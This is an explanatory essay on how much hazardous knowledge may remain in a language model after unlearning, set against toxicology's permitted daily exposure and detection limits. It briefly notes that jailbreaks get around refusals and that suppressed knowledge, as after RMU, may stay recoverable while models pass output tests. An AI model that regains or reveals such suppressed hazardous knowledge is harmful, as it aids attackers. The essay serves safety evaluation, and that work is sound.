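# How much hazardous capability may remain in an AI model after removal: acceptance limits and the example of toxicology

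## What remains after hazardous knowledge is removed from a model, and why set a limit on it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, get most of their knowledge from enormous collections of text. These include material on dangerous viruses, software vulnerabilities and toxic chemicals, and a model trained on it may be able to help someone who wants to do harm. Developers mostly respond by training the model to refuse hazardous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in the model, and users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get around the refusals. Removing the knowledge is more thorough, but in practice it usually leaves some residual capability, meaning hazardous knowledge or skill that the model still has or can regain with modest effort. Someone has to decide how much residual capability is acceptable.

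### Two routes to removal

In data filtering, the developer removes hazardous text from the data before training, so that the model never learns it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point to two drawbacks in *The WMDP Benchmark*: anyone who can train the model further may put the information back, and most users have no say in what the model was trained on.

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The obvious alternative is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted text, but this costs too much for a large model. The idea of unlearning dates from 2015, and most of the early work grew out of privacy law, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). European rules let people demand the deletion of their data, but deleting data from a database does not change a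 model that has already learned from it. Researchers later applied the same tools to hazardous knowledge.

A developer who wants to unlearn something needs two bodies of text. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples of what it should keep. Many methods combine the two in a single training objective, which Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write as

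L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The first term falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. The second term, weighted by λ, rises if the model drifts on the retain set. Without the second term, methods that run training in reverse can ruin the model for everything else.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) splits the retain set into harmless text from the same field as the forget set and generic text from elsewhere, such as Wikipedia. The distinction matters because a method can look precise on the generic text while damaging ordinary biology as much as hazardous biology.

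### WMDP and RMU

Checking whether a removal worked requires a test of hazardous knowledge. Much of this research uses a public benchmark called WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so blind guessing scores 25%.

The name includes "proxy" because a public exam on building weapons would help people build them. The questions instead cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the dangerous material. At least two experts checked each question, and the team removed any they thought sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 biology questions private because they were too hazardous to publish, and used them to check the proxy. One model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before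 and after unlearning. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one model, one unlearning method and one field.

A WMDP score is also easier to interpret at the bottom than at the top. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, whereas a high scorer may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. (They wrote that in 2024, when models reasoned a good deal less well than they do now.)

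Li and colleagues introduced the benchmark together with an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which changes the model's activations, the internal numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The forget term pushes one layer's activations on hazardous text toward a fixed random direction and makes them large, so that later layers can make little use of them. The retain term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. The forget sets were biology papers and cybersecurity documents, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

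Their results for three open models follow, in percent correct. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

This was a striking result for 2024, since the rival methods either left far more hazardous knowledge in place or severely damaged the model. Yet every WMDP score after removal was still 3 to 9 points above 25%. Li and colleagues fairly describe the Zephyr and Yi scores as near random. They aimed to lower WMDP accuracy while maintaining general performance, but they didn't specify what score would be low enough. The overall MMLU scores also obscure a sharp fall in accuracy on introductory virology and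 computer security, the harmless subjects closest to what RMU was meant to remove.

RMU is old by the standards of this field, but researchers still compare new methods with it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) compares removal methods in six settings. Most of the methods that left the model usable still left WMDP accuracy far above chance, so a sizeable remainder is still the usual outcome. Among these methods, RMU was one of three that were each the strongest in at least one setting.

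It is also uncertain whether RMU removes knowledge or only hides it. Ren and colleagues class it as suppression, in which the model may still encode the knowledge but behaves as if it had forgotten. Li and colleagues had found that simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations did little better than chance at recovering the knowledge, which is evidence against suppression. But they acknowledged that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) warns more generally that a model can pass tests of its outputs while recoverable traces of the forget set remain inside. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be good enough for harmful knowledge, even where privacy law would demand real removal. That seems right only as long as nobody can undo the suppression, which is hard to ensure for an open-weight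 model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The definition of residual capability therefore includes what a model can readily regain.

### Removing examples and removing a capability

The word "unlearning" covers two different jobs, and a limit that makes sense for one may not make sense for the other. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the first "untraining". It aims to cancel the influence of particular training examples, called the forget set, and the ideal result is the model that the developer would have got by training on everything else. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behavior, of which the forget set is only a sample. The ideal result is then a model trained on the same data without any example of the concept.

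If the forget set is one virology paper and fifty others in the training data repeat its contents, perfect untraining would leave the model almost unchanged, because a model never trained on that paper would have learned the same things from the others. This would satisfy a privacy request but would not make the model any safer.

The tests also differ. In privacy work, researchers use a standard test to infer whether a given text was in the training data. A model could pass this test for every document in the forget set and still retain thorough knowledge of the subject.

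Hazardous knowledge belongs to the second job. Triantafillou and colleagues put it there, and Ataee and Triantafillou likewise treat WMDP as a test of capability removal, while they place TOFU, a popular benchmark built on biographies of invented authors, closer to untraining. The question of how much may remain is therefore a question about capabilities, and results from privacy research carry over to it only with care. (Most authors still say "unlearning" for both.)

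Even the second definition has a gap, because it assumes that one could in principle identify all the training examples behind a concept. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that more general capabilities may have no such set. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses "knowledge" to mean something fairly localized, such as a fact or a pattern. Capabilities, by contrast, come from combining many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless on their own, so a model that has lost a particular chemical synthesis might work it out again from the ordinary chemistry it retains.

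WMDP rests on the more hopeful assumption that removing precursor knowledge also removes much of what depends on it. Both views may be partly true. But the more precursor knowledge a developer removes, the more useful science the model loses, as the virology scores already suggest.

### Where the pass mark comes from

A limit is needed because removal can be partial. Barez and colleagues observe that the law tends to treat deletion as binary, while in a trained model it is a matter of degree. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), unlearning should ideally leave a model unable to show the unwanted behavior even under attempts to extract it, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, or after a small amount of further training. The report adds that unlearning methods often fall short of this. *Machine Unlearning in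 2024*, a review from Stanford, remarks that in practice people happily deploy models they deem "sufficiently safe", with no formal guarantee.

An acceptance criterion is a pass mark, set in advance, for judging whether enough hazardous knowledge has been removed from a model. Setting it in advance matters because a developer who picks the mark after seeing the score can always choose one that the model passes.

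A 2025 paper shows what such a criterion looks like in its simplest form. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, require of an unlearned model M′ that

Pr[ y ∈ Y(k) | x; M′ ] ≤ ε, while C(M′) ≈ C(M)

Here x is any query, k is any item on the list of things to forget, and Y(k) is the set of responses that would reveal k. The probability that the model gives such a response must stay at or below a tolerance, ε (epsilon), while its overall capability C should stay about equal to that of the original model M. The condition applies only to responses, and the method in the paper leaves the original model's parameters unchanged. It adds a small component that checks each draft answer for leaks and rewrites it where necessary.

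Whether a model passes then depends on ε, which Kim and colleagues call "a small tolerance parameter". They neither give it a value nor derive it from harm. Their experiments compare how often different methods leak, which is a sensible way to rank methods but does not show whether any of them passes. On 400 questions about TOFU's invented authors, the original model revealed the target information 98.25% of the time. With the correcting component, the figure fell to 2.25%, or nine leaks, but nobody can tell whether that is below ε without a value for ε. The inequality also applies to every query separately, so a low average does not show that it holds, because a few questions could still leak every time.

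The same experiment makes it harder to decide what leak rate should count as complete removal. Kim and colleagues also tested a model that had never trained on the target biographies, and it leaked 23.75% of the time, ten times as often as the corrected model, because it guessed well. For example, when told that an author came from Baku, it correctly guessed that the city's rich history had inspired the author's books. The older standard requires an unlearned model to match one that never saw the data, so a leak rate of 23.75% would count as perfect. This hardly matters for invented novelists, but it matters for hazardous knowledge, because an answer can be dangerous even if the model inferred it from harmless facts.

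Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, reject the older standard for a related reason: similarity to a retrained model is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the target out of the outputs. Their own formulation also caps the risk at an ε, and applies the cap to the worst case over a whole range of rephrased queries. (The letter invites confusion. In the privacy literature ε usually measures how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one, which is another quantity altogether.)

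The fullest version of such a rule comes from Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. A removal passes only if three things hold together:

- the remaining influence of the target is at most ε;
- the usefulness that the model retains is at least η;
- the change in behavior unrelated to the target is at most κ.

These thresholds must hold for every route by which the knowledge might surface, under every kind of access or attack that the evaluators test, and every time they check. Evaluators declare all the thresholds before judging success, and if a test is missing, the claim of success is unsupported. Xu and colleagues specify much of what a proper criterion must cover, but their rule works equally well with a lax or strict ε.

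Other work chooses its thresholds in a similar way. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) flags a training example as incompletely unlearned when its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds a threshold "near 0". A badly chosen threshold can also mislead by being too strict. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports that only 3 of 820 candidate models met a fixed set of three conditions, and attributes this low rate to the conditions rather than to the unlearning methods.

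Drug manufacturers face a similar problem and set their limit in a more principled way. When a factory makes several medicines on shared equipment, traces of one can end up in the next, and patients swallow them. Such plants set acceptance criteria for cleaning by calculating the largest allowable carryover from one product to the next, taking into account the equipment surface that the two share (Tam, Alvarez and Arroyo, 2020). An industry standard quoted by Pharmaceutical Online (2022) defines the maximum safe carryover as the most residue that can pass into the next product "without presenting an appreciable health risk to patients". That amount is based on a health-based exposure limit such as the permitted daily exposure, a dose unlikely to harm someone who receives it every day for life. PharmTech's *Cleaning limits why 10 ppm criterion should be abandoned* reports that European guidance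 accepts such limits as a justification for the carryover a plant allows. The tolerance therefore starts from evidence about harm, which ε lacks. Searches in early December 2026 found no published work that applies carryover limits to machine unlearning, so the comparison is so far only an analogy.

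## How does toxicology turn harm data into a tolerated residue?

Drug makers in Europe take their method from the *Guideline on setting health based exposure limits for use in risk identification* (2014), published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's medicines regulator. The guideline covers factories that make different medicines on the same equipment, where traces of one medicine can end up in another. Patients accept a medicine's side effects because it also helps them, but traces of it in someone else's tablets may do harm without any benefit. No cleaning procedure removes every trace, so companies have to work out how much residue would be safe for anyone who might swallow it.

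Toxicologists identify the hazards of a substance and decide which of its effects are critical. They then find the highest dose that did not cause those effects and divide it by factors that allow for uncertainty. The result is the substance's permitted daily exposure (PDE), which assumes that a person takes in the residue every day for life.

### From harm data to a starting dose

Toxicologists identify hazards by reviewing the evidence on what harms a substance can cause, and they consider doses later. EMA expects a review of all the available animal and human data, including studies of repeated dosing, cancer, DNA damage, fertility and fetal development, as well as the effects that doctors have seen in patients. Drug companies already have most of these studies for an approved drug, because they needed them to get approval. A drug still in early trials has much less data, and the toxicologist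 has to judge how far the gaps undermine the limit.

The critical effect is normally the sign of harm that appears at the lowest dose in animal studies. A toxicologist can set it aside only with clear evidence that it isn't relevant to people. Toxicologists also consider effects in patients, including the drug's intended effect. For example, a drop in blood pressure is the purpose of a hypertension drug, but it is an adverse effect in someone taking an antibiotic that contains residue of that drug.

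For each critical effect, the toxicologist looks for the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which the effect was not seen. Suppose researchers give three groups of rats 1, 5 and 25 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight each day. The rats on 25 mg develop liver damage and the others stay healthy, so the NOAEL is 5 mg/kg a day. If several animal studies show the same effect, the toxicologist uses the lowest of their NOAELs in the calculation. If even the lowest tested dose caused some harm, the toxicologist can use that dose, the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL), and compensate with an extra factor later.

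The word "observed" matters in these names because the levels depend on the doses tested and the size of the study. The rat study can't show whether liver damage begins at 6 mg/kg or at 24, because nobody tested a dose in between. A small study can also miss a rare effect, which has the awkward result of raising the NOAEL and making the eventual limit laxer.

EMA therefore accepts alternatives such as the benchmark dose. To find it, a toxicologist fits a curve to the results at all the doses, picks a small amount of harm (such as a 5% increase), and reads off the dose that would produce it. Toxicologists usually take the lower end of the statistical range around that dose, so that a small or noisy study gives a stricter limit. WHO's *Points to consider when including Health-Based Exposure Limits (HBELs) in cleaning validation* (2021) treats the NOAEL, the LOAEL and the benchmark dose as different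 kinds of "point of departure", the dose from which the calculation starts.

The starting point doesn't have to come from studies in whole animals. *Next-generation risk assessment* derived one for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, by combining laboratory toxicity data with a computer model of how the drug moves through the body. The resulting PDE was stricter than the traditional one. This gives some support for setting limits from indirect evidence, though it comes from a single, much-studied drug.

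### Dividing by what nobody knows

The formula for the PDE is

PDE = (NOAEL × weight adjustment) / (F1 × F2 × F3 × F4 × F5)

EMA borrowed it from *Q3C (R8)*, a guideline on the solvents that manufacturing leaves behind in medicines. The guideline comes from ICH, the international body in which regulators and the drug industry agree on common standards. The weight adjustment turns a dose per kilogram into a dose per person. ICH uses 50 kg rather than the more common 60 or 70 kg because a lower weight gives a slightly stricter limit.

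| Factor | What it allows for | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Differences between the test species and people | 2 to 12 |
| F2 | Differences between one person and another | 10 |
| F3 | Studies too short to show long-term harm | 1 to 10 |
| F4 | Especially severe harm, such as birth defects or nerve damage | 1 to 10 |
| F5 | Lack of a dose without effect | 1 to 10 |

The guideline gives its most explicit reasoning for F1. Small animals have more surface area for their weight than large ones, and ICH assumes that surface area is proportional to body mass to the power 0.67. By this calculation, a 28-gram mouse has 11.8 times as much surface area for its weight as a 50-kilogram person, and the guideline uses a factor of 12 for mice. The factor is 5 for rats and 2 for dogs. The guideline gives no such calculation for the factor of 10 for differences between people, which it applies throughout.

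ICH sets F3 to 1 if the study lasted at least half the animal's lifetime, which is a year for a rodent. F3 is 2 for a six-month rodent study, 5 for a three-month one, and 10 for anything shorter. F4 involves more judgment. It is 10 for a drug that causes malformations in the young of healthy mothers, and 1 for one that harms the fetus only when it also poisons the mother.

ICH uses acetonitrile, a common solvent, as an example. Mice that received it for 13 weeks showed no effect at 50.7 mg/kg a day. Multiplying that dose by an assumed human body weight of 50 kg gives 2,535 mg a day. ICH then divides by 600, the product of 12 for extrapolating from mice to humans, 10 for variation among humans, and 5 for the short length of the study. The result is a permitted daily exposure (PDE) of about 4.2 mg.

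With these values, the total divisor for an animal study ranges from 20, for a long study in dogs that found a clear no-effect dose and no severe effects, to 120,000 if every factor is at its maximum. EMA also allows another factor, such as 10, when nobody has studied the effects on reproduction. Good human data make the divisor smaller, because F1 drops out and often only F2 and perhaps F5 remain. Weaker evidence therefore makes the limit stricter, which gives a company that finds its limit too tight a reason to pay for a better study. In the published definitions of unlearning, by contrast, the tolerance ε does not change with the strength of the evidence.

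If different critical effects lead to different PDEs, the company usually takes the lowest. The choice of effect can change the PDE more than the choice of factors does, as happened with N-methylpyrrolidone, another solvent. In early 2000 an ICH expert group reviewed a two-year feeding study in rats and agreed to raise the PDE from 48.4 to 207 mg a day. Members of the group then brought up a different study, in which pregnant rats had inhaled the solvent. Their young gained weight more slowly and did worse at difficult learning tasks. The study had found no dose without an effect, so F5 was set at 5, and F4 was also set at 5 because the harm was to the developing brain. The new PDE was 5.3 mg a day, 39 times lower than the one the group had just agreed on. The experts admitted that they didn't know whether the effect was permanent, or whether the low body weight explained it, and decided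 to be cautious.

New data can also lower a limit years after it was set. ICH cut the PDE for tetrahydrofuran from 121 mg a day to 7.2 mg after two long studies found tumors in rats and mice.

A PDE also depends on how the substance is taken. APIC's *Guidance on Aspects of Cleaning Validation in Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Plants* (2019), from a European industry committee, includes a hypothetical drug with a limit of 410 micrograms (µg) a day if the next product is a tablet. The limit falls to 6.6 µg if the next product is an injection, because far more of the drug reaches the bloodstream when injected.

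### Substances that the formula does not fit

The formula assumes that there is a dose below which a substance does no harm. For many substances that damage DNA, toxicologists can't find such a dose, and EMA considers any exposure to them a risk. The formula can't give a safe dose for these substances, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

For DNA-damaging impurities, the accepted figure is the threshold of toxicological concern (TTC), 1.5 µg per person per day. A lifetime of exposure at that level carries a theoretical risk of one additional cancer per 100,000 patients. EMA argues that the risk from factory residues is below one in a million, because the residue shrinks from batch to batch and nobody takes it for life. A company that has good cancer data on the substance itself should use those data instead of the default. If there is solid evidence of a threshold for harm,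 it can return to the PDE formula.

A permitted daily exposure (PDE) is expected to harm nobody, whereas a threshold of toxicological concern (TTC) allows a small risk. In theory, a million people exposed at the TTC for life could suffer ten extra cancers, and regulators have explicitly accepted that risk. A developer who calls a benchmark score "near random" has not said how much risk they are accepting.

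Toxicologists also use the TTC for substances about which they know very little. According to APIC, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first developed the idea for chemicals that migrate out of packaging, with a single value of 1.5 µg a day. In 2005 a group led by Dolan adapted it to drug factories, with three defaults:

- 1 µg a day for compounds that are likely to cause cancer;
- 10 µg a day for those likely to be potent or highly toxic;
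- 100 µg a day for those that are likely to be neither.

A chemist can often place a new compound in one of these classes from its structure and a few laboratory tests. APIC calls the approach "a probability-based screening tool". Toxicologists can estimate the probabilities for an untested chemical because they have measured the toxicity of many others. EMA accepts this kind of default limit for drugs in early trials, but expects companies to calculate a specific limit once they have more data.

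Strong sensitizers, drugs that readily provoke allergic reactions, are a harder case. In a sensitive person, the reaction can range from a mild rash to fatal anaphylaxis. If the data do not support any acceptable level, or if the factory cannot adequately control the risk, European manufacturing rules require a dedicated facility, with equipment used for nothing else. The method therefore allows for a finding that no residue is tolerable. The nearest equivalent for a language model is probably filtering the training data.

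Protein drugs can be treated more leniently. Heat and extreme pH break proteins down, and cleaning usually involves one or both, so the residue is often inactive. EMA says that companies may not need a PDE for the intact drug in such cases. Teasdale, Naumann and colleagues (2016), in *EMA Guideline on Setting Health-Based Exposure Limits*, add that a company should return to using a PDE if it can't show that the drug has broken down. This somewhat resembles the argument that suppressing hazardous knowledge is good enough, except that the protein fragments can't easily be turned back into the drug.

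### From a daily dose to a limit on the equipment

A PDE describes what a patient may swallow, while the people who clean the equipment need to know how much they may leave on it. WHO gives the conversion:

maximum safe carryover = PDE × batch size of the next product / maximum daily dose of the next product

Dividing the new product's batch size by its maximum daily dose gives the number of daily doses in the batch. Each dose may contain up to one PDE of the old product, so multiplying the number of doses by the PDE gives the total residue allowed in the batch. Dividing that total by the area of equipment that the two products share gives a limit per unit of surface.

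In an invented example, a factory makes product A and then product B on the same equipment. The best evidence on product A is a three-week study in rats, with a NOAEL of 5 mg/kg a day. F1 is 5 for rats, F2 is 10 as always, and F3 is 10 because the study was short. F4 is 1 because the harm was not severe, and F5 is 1 because the study found a no-effect dose.

PDE = (5 mg/kg × 50 kg) / (5 × 10 × 10 × 1 × 1) = 250 / 500 = 0.5 mg a day

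A batch of product B weighs 100 kg, and patients take at most 1 g of it a day, so the batch contains 100,000 daily doses. Each dose may contain up to 0.5 mg of residue, so the maximum safe carryover is 50 g. The two products share 50 square metres of equipment, so the limit is 1 g per square metre, or 100 µg per square centimetre.

That is a lot of residue. It would probably be visible, and WHO expects equipment to look clean whatever the calculation allows, so in practice the cleaners would have to do better than the toxicology demands. (Plants often set their working limits below the health-based one for other reasons as well, and they need a chemical test sensitive enough to measure the residue at the limit.)

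The limit for product A's residue also depends on product B, the next product made. If batches of B weighed 50 kg and patients took 2 g a day, the same PDE would allow only 12.5 g of residue. A factory with dozens of products can calculate a limit for every pairing, or follow APIC and take the worst case, in which the residue with the lowest PDE enters the next product with the fewest daily doses per batch.

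The calculation also assumes that all the residue passes into the next batch and spreads evenly through it. For tablets, APIC considers a complete transfer possible in the worst case. In chemical synthesis, much of the residue leaves with the solvent or stays behind in a filter, so APIC thinks limits five to ten times higher are reasonable. The assumption that residue spreads evenly is more doubtful, because some parts of a machine are much harder to clean than others. APIC therefore wants the total to stay below the maximum carryover and each part to hold no more residue than expected for that part. With a limit on the total alone, a plant could scrub some parts very thoroughly and leave others dirty. Average leak rates in unlearning have the same weakness as a limit on the total alone.

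### The older rules

Before EMA's guideline, most companies used simpler rules. *Do visible residue limits make 10 ppm carryover limit obsolete* credits two industry authors, Fourman and Mullen, with popularizing them, in an article of 1993. Cleaned equipment had to meet all three of these conditions:

- the maximum daily dose of the next product contains no more than one thousandth of a minimum daily dose of the previous one;
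- the next product contains no more than 10 parts per million (ppm) of the previous one;
- nobody can see any residue on the equipment.

Some companies departed from these criteria and chose one hundredth of a dose, or 100 ppm (BioProcess Online, 2023). The criteria also had less official standing than many people assumed. The FDA mentioned them in *Validation of Cleaning Processes* (1993), a guide for its inspectors that is not binding even on the agency. BioProcess Online stresses that the FDA neither endorses nor imposes them. *Cleaning limits* likewise argues that health authorities never required 10 ppm and that the industry should drop it.

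EMA's *Concept Paper on the development of toxicological guidance* (2011) called the 10 ppm and one-thousandth rules "arbitrary". The rules took no account of the available toxicology or how long a patient might be exposed, so they "may be too restrictive or not restrictive enough". Both criticisms are valid in the invented example. The table below assumes that the lowest dose of product A is 100 mg a day, and the last row shows what would happen if product A damaged DNA.

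| Rule | Product A allowed per patient per day | Total carryover | Limit per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDE | 500 µg | 50 g | 100 µg |
| One thousandth of a dose | 100 µg | 10 g | 20 µg |
| 10 ppm | 10 µg | 1 g | 2 µg |
| TTC, if product A damaged DNA | 1.5 µg | 0.15 g | 0.3 µg |

If product A has ordinary toxicity, the 10 ppm rule is 50 times stricter than the evidence requires, and the factory uses time and solvent on extra cleaning that makes nobody safer. If product A damages DNA, the same rule allows nearly seven times the TTC. The rule can also be too lax with less extreme numbers. In one of APIC's examples, an exposure limit of 2 µg a day, a next batch of 50 kg and a daily dose of 250 mg give a maximum carryover of 0.4 g, but the 10 ppm rule would allow 0.5 g.

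The one-thousandth rule is easier to defend because it starts from the drug's potency. Teasdale and colleagues reason that for a well-studied drug, dividing the lowest effective dose by 10 would allow for differences between people, and dividing by a further 3 would reach a dose with no effect. Together these factors make 30, so dividing by 1,000 leaves a wide margin. But this reasoning holds only if the drug's intended effect is also the first to appear as the dose rises. For a drug that damages DNA and causes cancer, taken at 750 mg a day, the rule would allow 750 µg a day, or 500 times the TTC.

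*Comparison of Permitted Daily Exposure with 0.001 Minimal Daily Dose* (2017) calculated both limits for 140 drug substances made by Novartis. For 12 of them (9%), the PDE was lower than one thousandth of the minimum dose, so the old rule allowed too much. For 75 (53%), the PDE was at least 50 times higher than the old limit. A company with more cancer drugs would have had a larger share in the risky group. Cancer patients often receive the highest dose they can tolerate, while harm to a fetus may begin at a far lower dose, so a thousandth of the patient's dose is still too much. For two of the risky drugs, the PDE was only about a hundredth of what the old rule permitted (Lovsin Barle, 2017, *Key points to recognize quality in HBEL and associated monograph*).

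The rule is also vague. *Comparison of Permitted Daily Exposure* points out that "minimum daily dose" has no official definition, so two companies could follow the rule in good faith and arrive at quite different limits. Patients may start carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, on 100 mg a day and end up on 1,200 mg. Irbesartan, a blood pressure drug, has a lowest treatment dose of 75 mg but acts on the body at 10 mg.

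Even so, regulators have not abandoned the limit of one thousandth of the minimum dose. The minutes of an EMA workshop record that this limit would normally be conservative enough for many long-established products. The agency wanted to spare manufacturers without their own toxicologists from commissioning full assessments of drugs that were plainly low-hazard. Some of the resistance came from industry. In slides for a 2017 EMA workshop, Lovsin Barle asked the agency to delete the reference to one thousandth of a dose because it contradicted what EMA had said in 2011. WHO lets a plant keep an old limit if it is stricter than the health-based one. *Determination of Cleaning Limits Considering Toxicological Risk Evaluation* calls all three old criteria obsolete, but this goes too far, because WHO still wants equipment to be visibly clean.

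### How far experts disagree

There is no official list of PDEs for medicines, so each company calculates its own values. WHO notes that different people sometimes reach different values for the same substance, and asks manufacturers to find out why. Lovsin Barle says the values usually differ by up to tenfold.

A later comparison supports that figure. Sehner, Bernier and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of permitted daily exposure (PDE) values for active pharmaceutical ingredients (APIs)*, collected the limits that several companies had set for amlodipine, hydrochlorothiazide, metformin, morphine and omeprazole. For each drug, the values lay within a factor of ten. Morphine had the widest spread because the companies had started from different doses and divided by different factors. Company policy and expert judgment also contributed. Sehner and colleagues conclude that the method is robust.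 However, they all work for pharmaceutical companies, and they picked five marketed drugs, several of them decades old, with extensive human data. Agreement on a new compound could well be worse.

Whether a factor of ten matters depends on what the limit is for. In the invented example, one expert might allow 50 g and another 5 g. Both amounts are well above the 1 g that the 10 ppm rule allows, so even this rough expert judgment shows that the old rule was needlessly strict. bibra's *Bisphenol A (BPA) controversy*, a commentary by two toxicologists, describes their field as "a ball-park science" in which numbers usually warrant only one significant figure.

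The same commentary describes a much worse disagreement over bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that gets into food and that everyone consumes in small amounts. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) lowered its tolerable daily intake from 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, a 20,000-fold cut, according to a European Medicines Agency report on its own disagreement with EFSA. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reviewed essentially the same studies and set a limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times higher. EFSA found that typical diets exceed its new limit by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in every age group, while most people's intake is roughly within the German limit.

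Much of the dispute is about the choice of critical effect. EFSA used a small increase in one type of immune cell in mice. The BfR does not accept that this change predicts any illness in people. British advisers have sided with the BfR, while a group of about 40 academics supports EFSA. No adjustment factor can settle this, because the experts disagree about whether the increase is itself a harm or only an early sign of one that may never come. A WMDP score has a similar problem. It measures something many steps removed from an attack, so experts could agree on all the arithmetic and still disagree widely about how many points above chance are too many.

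## What can tests detect, and what does a score at chance level show?

Anyone who argues about how many points above chance are too many assumes that the test can detect a small amount of remaining capability. Chemists who look for drug residue on factory equipment face the same difficulty and have precise terms for it.

### What "not detected" means in chemistry

EMA's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) defines two limits for a method that measures small amounts. The detection limit is the lowest amount of a substance that the method can detect, though not necessarily measure exactly. The quantification limit is the lowest amount that it can measure with suitable precision and accuracy. Both depend on noise, the slight variation in an instrument's readings from one measurement to the next, even for a blank (a sample without the substance). By convention,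 the signal is about three times the noise at the detection limit and at least ten times the noise at the quantification limit.

Oddly, the detection limit is not the reading at which a chemist should report a detection. The Analytical Methods Committee (2019), in *The edge of reason*, explains that there are two thresholds. If blank readings average x₀ and have a standard deviation of s, then

critical value = x₀ + 1.645 s

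detection limit = x₀ + 3.3 s

A reading above the critical value counts as a detection, because a blank sample gives one only 5% of the time. The detection limit is the true amount that gives such a reading 95% of the time.

Suppose that blank readings average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 µg per square centimetre. The critical value is then about 1.6 µg and the detection limit 3.3 µg. Equipment that carries 1.6 µg will give a reading below the critical value half the time, and the chemist will then report "not detected". From such a reading, the chemist can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the true amount is less than 3.3 µg.

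Whether that is good enough depends on how much is acceptable. In the invented factory of the previous section, the equipment limit was 100 µg if product A had ordinary toxicity and 0.3 µg if it damaged DNA. A negative result with this method would easily show that the equipment met the first limit, but not that it met the second. Smith (1991), in *Regional Guidance on Handling Chemical Concentration Data Near the Detection Limit*, a manual for the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the real example of trichloroethene, a solvent that can contaminate drinking water. Failing to detect it shows that the water is safe if the detection limit is 0.05 parts per billion, but not if the limit is 50 parts per billion. Smith considers it wrong, ethically as well as technically, to leave the detection limit out of a risk assessment.

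Smith also discusses what number to use when a test finds nothing. Zero is reasonable if there is no particular reason to expect the substance, as in a river sample taken upstream of the polluted site. For a well downstream of known contamination, the usual choice is half the detection limit. An unlearned model is more like the downstream well, since it had the knowledge before removal.

Poor sampling can also produce a negative result. The FDA therefore expects a company to show, before it draws any conclusions, that its sampling and chemical test together can recover residue from the equipment, and what share they recover. PIC/S's *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026), a guide for medicines inspectors and manufacturers, includes the same requirement. It also calls for companies to state the detection and quantification limits in the cleaning plan.

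All of these calculations start from the blank, which a chemist can prepare and measure. The right blank for a language model is much less obvious.

### Why 25% is a poor zero

The usual acceptance limit is 25%, the score for random guessing on WMDP. But a model that is ignorant of hazardous biology can score higher if it doesn't guess at random. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, presumably because the question writers qualified the correct answers more carefully.

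Three language models were also given the four options without the question, and they scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. The training data of the highest scorer, Llama 3.3 70B, reportedly ended before the benchmark came out, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers. Some of its success may still reflect real knowledge. Some questions list one true statement about a virus and three false ones, so a model that knows some virology can pick the true one without seeing the question.

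After RMU, two models scored about 31% on the biology questions, which is close to random. O'Brien and colleagues trained other models on data from which they had filtered the hazardous biology, and those models scored about 40% on the same questions. The comparison is loose because the models differ in other ways too, but it suggests that 31% is lower than ignorance alone would produce, and that RMU also disrupted the models' ability to make sensible guesses.

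A model that answers "B" to every question will also score about 25%, whatever knowledge it contains. A score at chance level therefore shows that the model's answers carried no information about which option was right, but the model may still contain that information.

O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected sets of questions. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. Three random guessers would all be right on only about 20 of the original 1,273 questions, so most of the 405 were guessable. A model trained on unfiltered data scored 73% on the 405 and 43% on the remaining 868, so its score on the full benchmark overstated its knowledge.

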